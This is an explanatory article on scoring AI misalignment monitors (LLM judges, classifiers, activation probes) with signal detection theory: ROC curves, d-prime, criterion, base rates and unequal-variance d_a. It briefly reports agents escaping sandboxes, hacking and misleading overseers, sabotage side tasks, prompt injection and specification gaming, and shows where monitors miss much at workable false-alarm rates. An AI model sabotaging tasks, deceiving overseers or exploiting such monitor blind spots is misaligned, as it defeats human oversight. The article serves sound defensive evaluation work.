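# Unequal-variance signal detection theory as a way to characterise misalignment monitors

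## What a misalignment monitor does and how it is scored

A misalignment monitor is a system that reads what an AI did, said or computed and scores how likely it is that the AI misbehaved, for instance by sabotaging its task or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of deciding from noisy evidence whether something is present, applies to these monitors as it does to people and other instruments. The theory grew out of work on wartime radar, and psychologists later used it to study hearing, vision and memory. Its unequal-variance version allows the evidence to vary more when the thing is present than when it is absent, or the other way round.

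Developers now run such monitors over the AI agents that work inside their own companies. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or an email account. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to agents that in recent months escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. Better training is not enough to solve this problem. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that training against covert misbehaviour may remove it or may only teach the model to conceal it better, and that developers cannot reliably tell which has happened.

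### Three kinds of monitor

The easiest monitor to set up is a prompted LLM judge, a language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. In Storf and colleagues' study, the judge reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and what the tools returned. The researchers first remove the agent's private reasoning because, in their view, it can be unfaithful or illegible and future agents may not produce any. The judge then writes out its own reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If it refuses or gives no valid score, the researchers record a 5, which puts every such failure in the middle of the scale, whatever the agent did. Other judges use a finer scale (those in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments score each step of an agent's work from 0 to 100), and some answer only yes or no.

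A trained text classifier reads the same sort of text, but its developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing it a prompt. The best-known recipe comes from Constitutional Classifiers (2025). Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language specification of the behaviour they want to detect. A strong language model generates synthetic examples that fit the specification, and the developers train a classifier on them. Storf and colleagues model their method on this recipe but use the synthetic data to choose and refine prompts, so their monitors are still judges. A trained classifier normally outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds it assigns to misbehaviour. A logit can be any real number, and the logistic function converts it to a probability.

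An activation probe reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes each word. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one position. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes of this kind and several larger ones, including a small transformer that combines activations from multiple layers and positions. Their training data was 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the AI stated something it had reason to believe false. The probes output a number between 0 and 1. To use one on a working agent, they insert a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "Yes." once and "No." once, and take the difference between the two probe scores. Probes need little extra compute because the agent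 computes its activations anyway, which probably explains their position in deployed systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring with activation probes in the bottom layer and a model-based reviewer in the next, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking the agent whether it had done anything wrong. Their baseline score is the log-probability of the reply that admits wrongdoing minus the log-probability of the reply that denies it. This method is useful well beyond their experiment because it produces a graded score from a model that would otherwise give only a yes-or-no answer.

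### Hits and false alarms

A score becomes an alarm only when somebody picks a threshold and flags every case that scores at or above it. (With a yes/no judge, the threshold sits somewhere inside the judge, and the operator can move it only by changing the prompt.) To find out how well this works, researchers need cases where they know the answer. A positive is a case in which the AI misbehaved, and a negative is one in which it did not. Suppose a monitor goes through 200 such cases and the threshold produces these counts:

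| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Negatives | 10 (false alarms) | 90 (correct rejections) | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of positives that the monitor flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. It is also called the true positive rate (TPR) in machine learning and the hit rate (H) in psychology. The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that the monitor flags, here 10/100 = 0.10. It is also called the false positive rate (FPR) or F. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. Raising the threshold can lower either rate or leave it unchanged, and lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

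Research groups also differ in what they count as a positive. Storf and colleagues label whole trajectories, where a trajectory is one complete run of an agent on a task. They secretly gave the agent a harmful side task and counted the run as positive only if an automatic check confirmed that the agent had carried it out. They dropped runs in which the agent received the side task but did not complete it, about 49% of the runs with a side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues label single steps, and count a step as positive if it comes at or after the first action that a separate language model identifies as part of the side task. Both groups had to instruct their agents to misbehave, because current models seldom scheme spontaneously when researchers are looking for examples. Their detection rates are therefore rates for instructed misbehaviour, and they are in different units because one is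 a share of trajectories and the other a share of steps.

### Building an ROC curve by hand

Each threshold gives one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom.

Take ten transcripts, five positive and five negative, that an imaginary judge has scored from 0 to 100. The positives score 95, 85, 70, 60 and 30. The negatives score 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10. With the threshold above 95 the judge flags nothing, and the curve starts at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. Then the threshold comes down one score at a time:

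| Flag at or above | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 85 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 80 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each positive moves the curve up by a fifth, and each negative moves it right by a fifth. At 60, where a positive and a negative tie, the curve moves diagonally. If a monitor assigned scores at random, its curve would on average follow the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

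The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarises the curve in one number. For the ten transcripts, we can find it by adding the areas of vertical strips, each 0.2 wide. The average heights of the strips, from left to right, are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, so the total area is 0.2 × 3.9 = 0.78.

There is a second way to the same number, and it makes the meaning plainer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes AUROC as a probability about pairs:

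AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ the score of a random negative. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. The positives that scored 95 and 85 each score higher than all five negatives. The positive at 70 scores higher than four, and the one at 60 scores higher than three and ties with one, which counts as half. The positive at 30 scores higher than two. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 3.5 + 2 = 19.5 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, or 0.78 again.

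Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.7% for their strongest probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding tasks with hidden side tasks, and 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. This means that, given one step of sabotage and one innocent step, the probes score the sabotage higher about 99 times in 100, and the text monitor about 98 times. (The comparison leaves out some strong commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, because they blocked too many of the requests.) The pairwise test is artificial, because an operator never receives two transcripts with a guarantee that exactly one is bad.

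### When misbehaviour is rare

An operator receives a stream in which nearly everything is innocent. Suppose that one trajectory in 10,000 is bad and that a company runs a million trajectories. There are 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1% the monitor flags 9,999 good trajectories. Even if it also flags every bad one, reviewers meet 100 false alarms for each true one, and with a detection rate of 80% they meet 125. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% there are about 1,000 false alarms, or 10 for each true one if the monitor still detects everything. It will usually detect less, since the threshold had to go up. If the detection rate falls to 50%, the ratio is 20 to 1. In general,

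false alarms per true alarm = F(1 − p) / (H p)

where p is the share of trajectories that are bad. When p is tiny, the ratio of F to H decides almost everything. If a review takes ten minutes, the first threshold (with 80% detection) costs about 1,680 hours of reading and the second about 175, for 80 and 50 discoveries respectively.

This problem doesn't show up in a typical test set. All of Storf and colleagues' datasets are half positive and half negative, which is a sensible way to measure the two rates but makes false alarms look far rarer, relative to hits, than they would be in use. Storf and colleagues acknowledge that even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm its auditors, and they compare monitors on the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%. In the example above, though, a rate of 20% would mean about 200,000 false alarms, so most of that range still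 lies at thresholds that no company could use.

The ordinary AUROC gives even less weight to the region where the false-alarm rate is tolerable. The strip below a 1% false-alarm rate is one hundredth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Two monitors can therefore differ by no more than one percentage point of AUROC even if one detects everything in that strip and the other detects nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe and the best text monitor also differ by one point, so a reader can't tell from AUROC alone which would do better at a 1% false-alarm rate.

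This problem also occurs in practice. In one of Gao's experiments, on recognising high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected only 64% of the positives. Another experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey them. The AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. This second result needs caution because 38 is below the minimum of 40 positives that Gao had set beforehand. The AUROC also measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, whereas the false-alarm budget applies to cases of ten attempts each, so the shape of the ROC curve may not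 be the whole explanation.

The mismatch between attempts and cases also affects the false-alarm rate. Gao calls the unit for which one alarm leads to one review the operational unit, and it may be a task, a request or a whole trajectory. If a monitor scores every step and any one flagged step sends the trajectory to a reviewer, false alarms accumulate. With n independent steps and a false-alarm rate of p per step, an innocent trajectory has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being flagged. That is about 40% for ten steps at 5% per step, and even at 1% per step it is about 39% for fifty steps. Real steps are not independent, and the true rate could be anywhere from p to the smaller of np and 1, so the only safe course is to measure it on the unit that people will review.

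Whoever sets the threshold of a misalignment monitor faces the same conflict as airport screeners and radiologists. Weapons and tumours are rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one can be disastrous, which favours a low one. Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that people are poor at finding the best compromise when the thing they are looking for is rare. Unlike a screener or radiologist, the person setting a monitor's threshold can write it down as a number and change it.

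### From radar to memory

Radar engineers drew the first receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves during the Second World War, when they needed to tell aircraft from noise on a receiver. In 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox used statistical decision theory to develop a general theory of detecting signals in noise, and Van Meter and Middleton published related work the same year. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook set out the theory for psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations, where the question might be whether a listener heard a faint tone. As Landy explains, the theory assumes that the observer reduces all the evidence to a single number, that this number varies from one occasion to the next even when nothing in the world has changed, and that the observer answers "yes" when it exceeds some criterion. The same assumptions can describe other tasks. In memory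 research, the number is the strength of a memory and the question is whether the person has met a word before. In medicine, the number may be a radiologist's impression of a mammogram or the result of a diagnostic test.

Researchers can't observe the number behind a human subject's judgement, so they have to infer how it behaves from patterns of yes and no answers or from confidence ratings. Most monitors log this number as a score, which makes them easier to study for some purposes. But researchers who have the scores usually report the AUROC, which discards much of the information in them.

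Two judges can have the same AUROC on the ten transcripts but detect different numbers of positives at the same false-alarm limit. Suppose a second judge gives its highest score to a negative and ranks all five positives above the other four negatives, except that its lowest positive ties with the highest of those four. It misorders the five pairs that include the top-scoring negative and gets half credit for the tied pair. That gives it 19.5 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.78, the same as the first judge. If the operator can tolerate no false alarms, the first judge detects two of the five positives and the second detects none. If the operator can tolerate one, the first detects three and the second four.

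This could easily be luck on ten transcripts, but on ten thousand it would show a real difference between the two judges, even though their AUROCs would still be equal. What can differ between two monitors with the same AUROC, and how can we measure it?

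## Sensitivity and criterion: what d-prime separates

The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that a monitor's scores for negatives and positives follow normal distributions of equal width, with the positives centred higher, and that the monitor flags everything above a threshold, called the criterion. Under these assumptions, monitors can differ only in their sensitivity, which is greater the further apart the two distributions are, and in where their criterion is set.

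### The equal-variance model

The units of the score don't matter because, as Landy points out, shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves both error rates as they were. So let the negatives have a mean of 0, and let both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the positives is then the distance between the two means in standard deviations. This distance is d′, pronounced "d-prime". With the threshold at t, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate are

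F = Φ(−t)

H = Φ(d′ − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The inverse of Φ is z, which turns a rate back into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. Applying z to both equations gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

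The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the point halfway between the two means, which is at d′/2:

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the monitor misses positives at the same rate as it flags negatives. If c is positive, the monitor needs stronger evidence to flag a case than it would at c = 0, and if c is negative, weaker evidence is enough. The monitor with 80 hits and 10 false alarms in the previous section's table of 200 cases has z(H) = 0.84 and z(F) = −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act.

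Some authors use the letter c for t itself. Landy does so in an example with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. His c is 0.385, which suggests a reluctance to report a signal, but the same criterion measured from the midpoint is −0.20, which indicates a bias towards reporting one. The formulas also fail when a monitor flags all the positives or none of the negatives, because z of 1 or 0 is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to each of the four cells of the table before calculating the rates.

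### Two monitors with the same d′

Suppose a strict monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 37% of positives, while a lenient one has a false-alarm rate of 16% and catches 84%.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monitor | −0.33 | −2.33 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Lenient monitor | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The two monitors could be the same model at different settings. Both have an AUROC of 0.92, since AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2) in this signal detection model. But balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of negatives left unflagged, is 0.68 for the strict monitor and 0.84 for the lenient one. Someone comparing them on balanced accuracy would probably conclude that the lenient monitor used a better model, and might pay to replace the strict one.

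The strict monitor's operators can catch 84% by lowering the threshold, if they can review 16% of innocent cases. To catch 84% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, they need a monitor with a d′ of about 3.3 (an AUROC of 0.99), because no threshold on the current one achieves both rates.

The same distinction matters when people do the checking. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. Remedies based on that finding would not work if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. The paper also describes radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because some required more evidence than others before reporting disease.

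### The likelihood ratio and the best threshold

To choose between the strict and the lenient setting, an operator needs to know how strong the evidence is at the threshold. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the height of the positives' curve at a given score divided by the height of the negatives' curve there. At the threshold it equals

exp[−(t − d′)²/2] / exp[−t²/2] = exp(d′t − d′²/2) = exp(d′c)

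For the lenient monitor the ratio is 1, so a score at the threshold is equally probable for a positive and a negative. For the strict monitor it is about 14. Many older papers report this ratio, called β, as their measure of bias. Stanislaw and Todorov note that β changes with d′, whereas c does not, which is one reason many authors now recommend c.

The best threshold follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the base rate of misbehaviour. Let C_miss be the extra cost of ignoring a positive instead of flagging it, and C_FA the extra cost of flagging a negative instead of ignoring it. Flagging a case with score x is worthwhile if

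Pr(positive | x) × C_miss > Pr(negative | x) × C_FA

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is positive are the likelihood ratio at x times p/(1 − p). Rearranging, the monitor should flag the case when

likelihood ratio at x > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA/C_miss]

In the equal-variance model the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, so this rule amounts to a single threshold. If R is the required ratio, the threshold is t = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′, which corresponds to a criterion of c = ln(R)/d′.

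Suppose that one case in 1,000 is bad and that a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms. The required ratio is 999/100, or about 10. For d′ = 2 this puts the threshold at 1 + 2.30/2 = 2.15 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a detection rate of 44%. Over a million cases, with costs counted in false alarms, the options compare as follows:

| | False alarms | Missed positives | Total cost |
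|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient monitor | 158,500 | 159 | 174,400 |
| No monitor | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Strict monitor | 10,000 | 628 | 72,800 |
| Best threshold | 15,700 | 560 | 71,700 |

With these costs, the lenient monitor is worse than no monitor, and moving its threshold would cut the total cost by more than half. The strict monitor is already within 2% of the lowest cost possible at any threshold, so only a better monitor would help much. With a d′ of 3.3 and its own best threshold, the total would fall to about 26,500.

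In practice, an alarm system can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that interrupt a robot when it appears to be failing. In one setting, a monitor detected 88% of failures, but the benefit of its alarms would have outweighed the harm of the interruptions only at a false-alarm rate of about 1.0% or below. The researchers had set the threshold for a nominal rate of 5%, which was already above that limit, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

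Few developers could say how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed act of sabotage. Gao describes the alternative of fixing a false-alarm budget and choosing the threshold that detects the most within it. A budget is easier to agree on, but it still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a 1% budget is optimal if a miss is 70 times as bad as a false alarm. If misbehaviour is ten times rarer, the same budget implies a ratio of about 700. An operator who finds the implied ratio absurd has a reason to change the budget.

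### Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and the g-mean

Developers seldom report d′ and c for monitors. The measures they do report combine H and F in other ways, and some also include the base rate:

- Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).
- F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flagged cases that are really positive), is 2pH / [p(1 + H) + (1 − p)F].
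- Youden's J is H − F, and balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the two always rank monitors identically.
- The g-mean is √[H(1 − F)].

For the strict and lenient monitors they come out as follows:

| | Strict, half the cases bad | Lenient, half the cases bad | Strict, 1 in 1,000 bad | Lenient, 1 in 1,000 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
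| Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Youden's J | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| g-mean | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Only d′ stays the same when the threshold moves. Changing only the base rate affects accuracy and F1, and here it reverses the order of the two monitors. The other measures don't change, provided that the positives and negatives are of the same kind as before and the monitor doesn't react to the new base rate. A prompted judge might react. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that stating a different base rate in the prompt often moved language models' criterion.

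Accuracy has a further weakness when misbehaviour is rare, since a monitor that never flags anything would score 0.999 in the right half of the table. It can also mislead on a balanced test set. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's recommendations, half of them wrong, and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have verified its work. When the claims became more elaborate, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The checkers still caught at least 99% of the errors, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Their d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68 and c from −0.94 to −1.58. Because there were almost no misses, the rise in d′ is weak evidence of better sensitivity, but there is no sign of a fall. Chen and colleagues say that a checker needs a more capable model if it lacks sensitivity and recalibration if its criterion is misplaced.

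They also calculate that the stricter checking would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That figure applies to a test set in which half the recommendations are wrong. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

F1 has caused confusion in research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. Researchers who want to know how well this reasoning reveals misbehaviour need a measure that doesn't. The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains that Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues chose the g-mean in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) for this reason. It gives the example of five models whose misbehaviour a monitor detects equally well, flagging 99% of positives and leaving 99% of negatives alone. F1 is 0.99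 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time but 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time (the post prints 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66), so the best-behaved model appears to be the hardest to monitor.

Later work often uses the square of the g-mean. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the detection rate by the share of negatives left unflagged. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a more elaborate version, which Guan and colleagues defined for experiments that intervene on what the model sees. Its researchers add a cue that points to a particular answer, but they cannot tell from a single response whether the model would have given that answer anyway. They therefore estimate the smallest fraction of cued answers that the cue must have caused, and expect a useful monitor to flag at least that fraction.

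All versions of the g-mean give 0 to a monitor that always flags or never does, which is an advantage over F1. But the g-mean still depends on the threshold. If two chains of thought differ in g-mean, one may have been less informative to the monitor, or the monitor may only have applied a stricter threshold to it. The blog post describes a related problem. A monitor that catches 64% of positives with no false alarms has the same g-mean as one that classifies 80% of each class correctly, though no company would regard the two as interchangeable.

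The best argument for balanced accuracy comes from a different use of judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, want to compare how often different models misbehave by running one judge over all of them. If the true rates of two models differ by Δ, the judge's reported rates differ by (H − F)Δ. Youden's J, which equals H − F, is therefore the factor by which an imperfect judge shrinks real differences, so maximising it is sensible for a judge with a fixed yes/no output.

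Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is less sensible for choosing a monitor that raises alarms. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, judge A catches 25% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and judge B catches 20% with no false alarms among 800 negatives. They prefer A, which has a J of 0.225 against B's 0.20. With half a case added to each cell, d′ is about 1.3 for A and 2.4 for B, though the exact value for B depends heavily on that correction. For rare misbehaviour B is surely the better choice, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, A would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

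Collot and colleagues also recommend the threshold that maximises J. In the equal-variance model, the likelihood ratio is 1 at that threshold, which is the lenient monitor's setting. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that this choice treats a miss as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the base rate, regardless of how the decision-maker weighs the two errors. The ratio is 3 at a base rate of 25% and 999 at 1 in 1,000. Youden had presented the index as treating both errors as equally undesirable, which is true only when half the cases are positive. Smits doesn't reject J outright, because weighting misses heavily can suit medical screening, where a positive result may only send somebody to a doctor.

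### Miss and false-alarm rates in AutoMonitor-Bench

Reporting both rates avoids the loss of information. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the miss rate, 1 − H, and the false-alarm rate, F, for 22 language models acting as monitors, most of them inexpensive models from 2025. The benchmark has 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a benign response to the same kind of task. The examples cover safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). Neither rate depends on the base rate of misbehaviour, but both depend on the threshold. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (the correlation between the two was −0.54), so part of the variation between monitors is probably a difference in criterion.

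The pair of rates is enough to calculate d′ and c. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on some of the monitors: a direct request for a verdict, a request for a verdict with quoted evidence, and a direct request preceded by a few labelled examples. They conclude that prompting mainly shifts the operating point. Their overall rates give these values, with d′ first and c second:

| | Direct | With evidence | With examples |
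|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83, 0.05 | 0.67, −0.34 | 0.97, −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.18, −0.36 | 1.05, −0.60 | 1.16, −0.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.39, −0.34 | 1.27, −0.84 | 1.33, −0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80, −0.12 | 1.20, −0.24 | 1.08, 0.01 |

The conclusion holds well for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Asking for evidence lowered both models' criterion for flagging and, if anything, slightly reduced their sensitivity. Qwen3-14B is an exception, because its d′ rose by half when it had to quote evidence. That is far more than chance would produce with about 1,500 cases in each class.

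The overall figures also don't show the large differences between categories. With the direct prompt, DeepSeek-V3 was better at telling misaligned responses from benign ones for sycophancy and bias (d′ = 1.25) than for specification gaming (d′ = 0.90). It caught 90% of specification gaming and only 67% of sycophancy and bias, but it also flagged 65% of the benign responses in the specification-gaming category, against 21% in the sycophancy and bias category. Somebody who looked only at the miss rates would wrongly conclude that sycophancy and bias was the category where the monitor most needed improvement.

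### What one operating point cannot show

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned some monitors, training them further on labelled examples. Training Qwen3-8B on insecure code raised its d′ for that kind of code from 1.3 to 4.6 and left c almost unchanged at about −0.4. On specification gaming in code, which was absent from its training, the miss rate rose from 43% to 90% and the false-alarm rate fell from 47% to 1%. Yang and colleagues count the higher miss rate as a failure to generalise, but by the formula d′ rose from 0.25 to 1.05. If that is right, the fine-tuned monitor had become better at telling gaming from honest work, and its operators only needed to lower the threshold.

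Youden's J (H − F) barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.09, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether anything improved. Each relies on an assumption about the ROC curve, the set of hit and false-alarm rates a monitor would produce as its threshold moved. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) explains that treating H − F as sensitivity implies a straight ROC line parallel to the diagonal. Using d′ implies the curve produced by two normal distributions with equal spreads. If the assumption is wrong, a change of threshold can look like a change of sensitivity. A larger sample makes this worse, because the false difference becomes easier to detect and will reliably replicate.

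A third reading of the Qwen3-8B figures is that sensitivity didn't change. Both of its results on specification gaming lie on a single ROC curve if the scores of positives have about 1.55 times the standard deviation of the scores of negatives. In that case, fine-tuning only raised the threshold on that task. The fine-tuned monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate aren't enough to distinguish these readings, because a model with unequal spreads has three unknowns: the distance between the means, the threshold and the ratio of the spreads. For the same reason, Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes/no data cannot test the assumption of equal spreads. In human detection experiments the assumption often fails, according to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, because the internal signal varies more when the target is present.

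The strict monitor has the same ambiguity. A false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 37% are consistent with equal spreads and d′ = 2, but also with positives that have twice the negatives' spread and a mean only 1.67 of the negatives' standard deviations higher. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would catch 14% of positives if the spreads are equal and 24% if they are unequal. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, equal spreads give the higher detection rate, 84% compared with 63%. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need data from at least one more threshold. They can then estimate the slope of the zROC, the ROC curve drawn in z units, and replace d′ with d_a, an index that allows for unequal spreads.

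## Unequal variance: the zROC slope and d_a

The strict monitor detected 37% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If its operators also measured both rates at a different threshold, they could work out whether the scores for positives have the same spread as the scores for negatives or twice the spread, assuming that both sets of scores are normally distributed.

### The zROC line

Let the negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as before, and let the positives have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t,

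F = Φ(−t)

H = Φ((μ − t)/σ)

Applying z to both equations gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Putting z(F) in place of −t removes the threshold:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(F)

The zROC, which plots z(H) against z(F), is a straight line. Its slope is 1/σ, the standard deviation of the negatives divided by that of the positives, and the line crosses the vertical axis at μ/σ. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain the slope by how the threshold moves. Each z value is the distance from the threshold to the mean of one class, measured in that class's standard deviations. If the threshold moves by one standard deviation of the negatives, it moves by 1/σ standard deviations of the positives.

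Suppose the strict monitor's operators lower the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 16%. z(F) rises from −2.33 to −1.0, a change of 1.33. If the detection rate rises to 84%, z(H) also rises by 1.33, from −0.33 to 1.0, so the slope is 1 and the positives and negatives have equal spread. If the detection rate rises to only 63%, z(H) rises by 0.67, so the slope is 0.5 and the positives have twice the spread of the negatives. The AUROC is 0.92 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, although the false-alarm and detection rates at the strict threshold are the same in both.

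The positives' scores are more spread out than the negatives' when the slope is below 1, and less spread out when it is above 1. In human recognition memory, the slope is typically about 0.8.

That reading depends on how researchers obtained the points. Experiments on people often build the curve from a yes/no answer followed by a confidence rating, treating a confident "yes" as the "yes" of a stricter observer. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million such trials with a true slope of 0.7. They then fitted a model with equal spreads, in which confidence tracked accuracy better after one answer than after the other, and it closely reproduced the slope. The slope for an LLM judge that gives a verdict and then a confidence level would presumably be ambiguous in the same way. A probe that outputs one continuous score would avoid this problem because its operators can move the threshold along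 the score itself.

### From the line to d_a and AUROC

Under this model, the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative is normally distributed with a mean of μ and a variance of 1 + σ². AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

The index d_a divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, which are 1 and σ:

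d_a = μ / √((1 + σ²)/2)

Substituting this into the previous equation gives

AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2)

When σ is 1, d_a equals d′. When the slope s is known, a single pair of rates is enough to calculate it:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s z(F)]

For example, if Qwen3-8B's results on specification gaming before and after fine-tuning lie on one curve, the curve's slope is about 0.65. The formula then gives a d_a of 0.27 for both, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

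A monitor's d_a and AUROC can each be calculated from the other, so someone who already knows the AUROC learns something new only from the slope.

### Three monitors with an AUROC of 0.95

Three hypothetical monitors all have an AUROC of 0.95 and therefore a d_a of 2.33. The wide monitor has a slope of 0.6, so its positives are more spread out than its negatives. The even monitor has a slope of 1.0. The narrow monitor has a slope of 1.4, so its positives are less spread out than its negatives.

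| | Wide | Even | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| zROC slope | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of positives (σ) | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Distance between means, in negatives' standard deviations (μ) | 3.20 | 2.33 | 2.02 |
| Distance between means, in positives' standard deviations (μ/σ) | 1.92 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| d_a | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Some authors report one of the two distances in the middle of the table as sensitivity, and may call it d′. The wide monitor is the best of the three when distance is measured in standard deviations of the negatives, but the worst when it is measured in standard deviations of the positives. Anyone comparing sensitivities from different papers therefore needs to check which standard deviation each paper used.

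Another index, d_e, divides the difference in means by the plain average of the two standard deviations. It is 2.40 for the wide monitor, 2.33 for the even one and 2.36 for the narrow one. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, prefer d_e to d_a for approximating how well an ideal observer could separate the two classes. They show that d_a can underestimate this by nearly 30% when the spreads are very unequal and the means are far apart. If the means are equal, d_a is zero, but an observer who knew both distributions could still do better than guessing by using the difference in spread.

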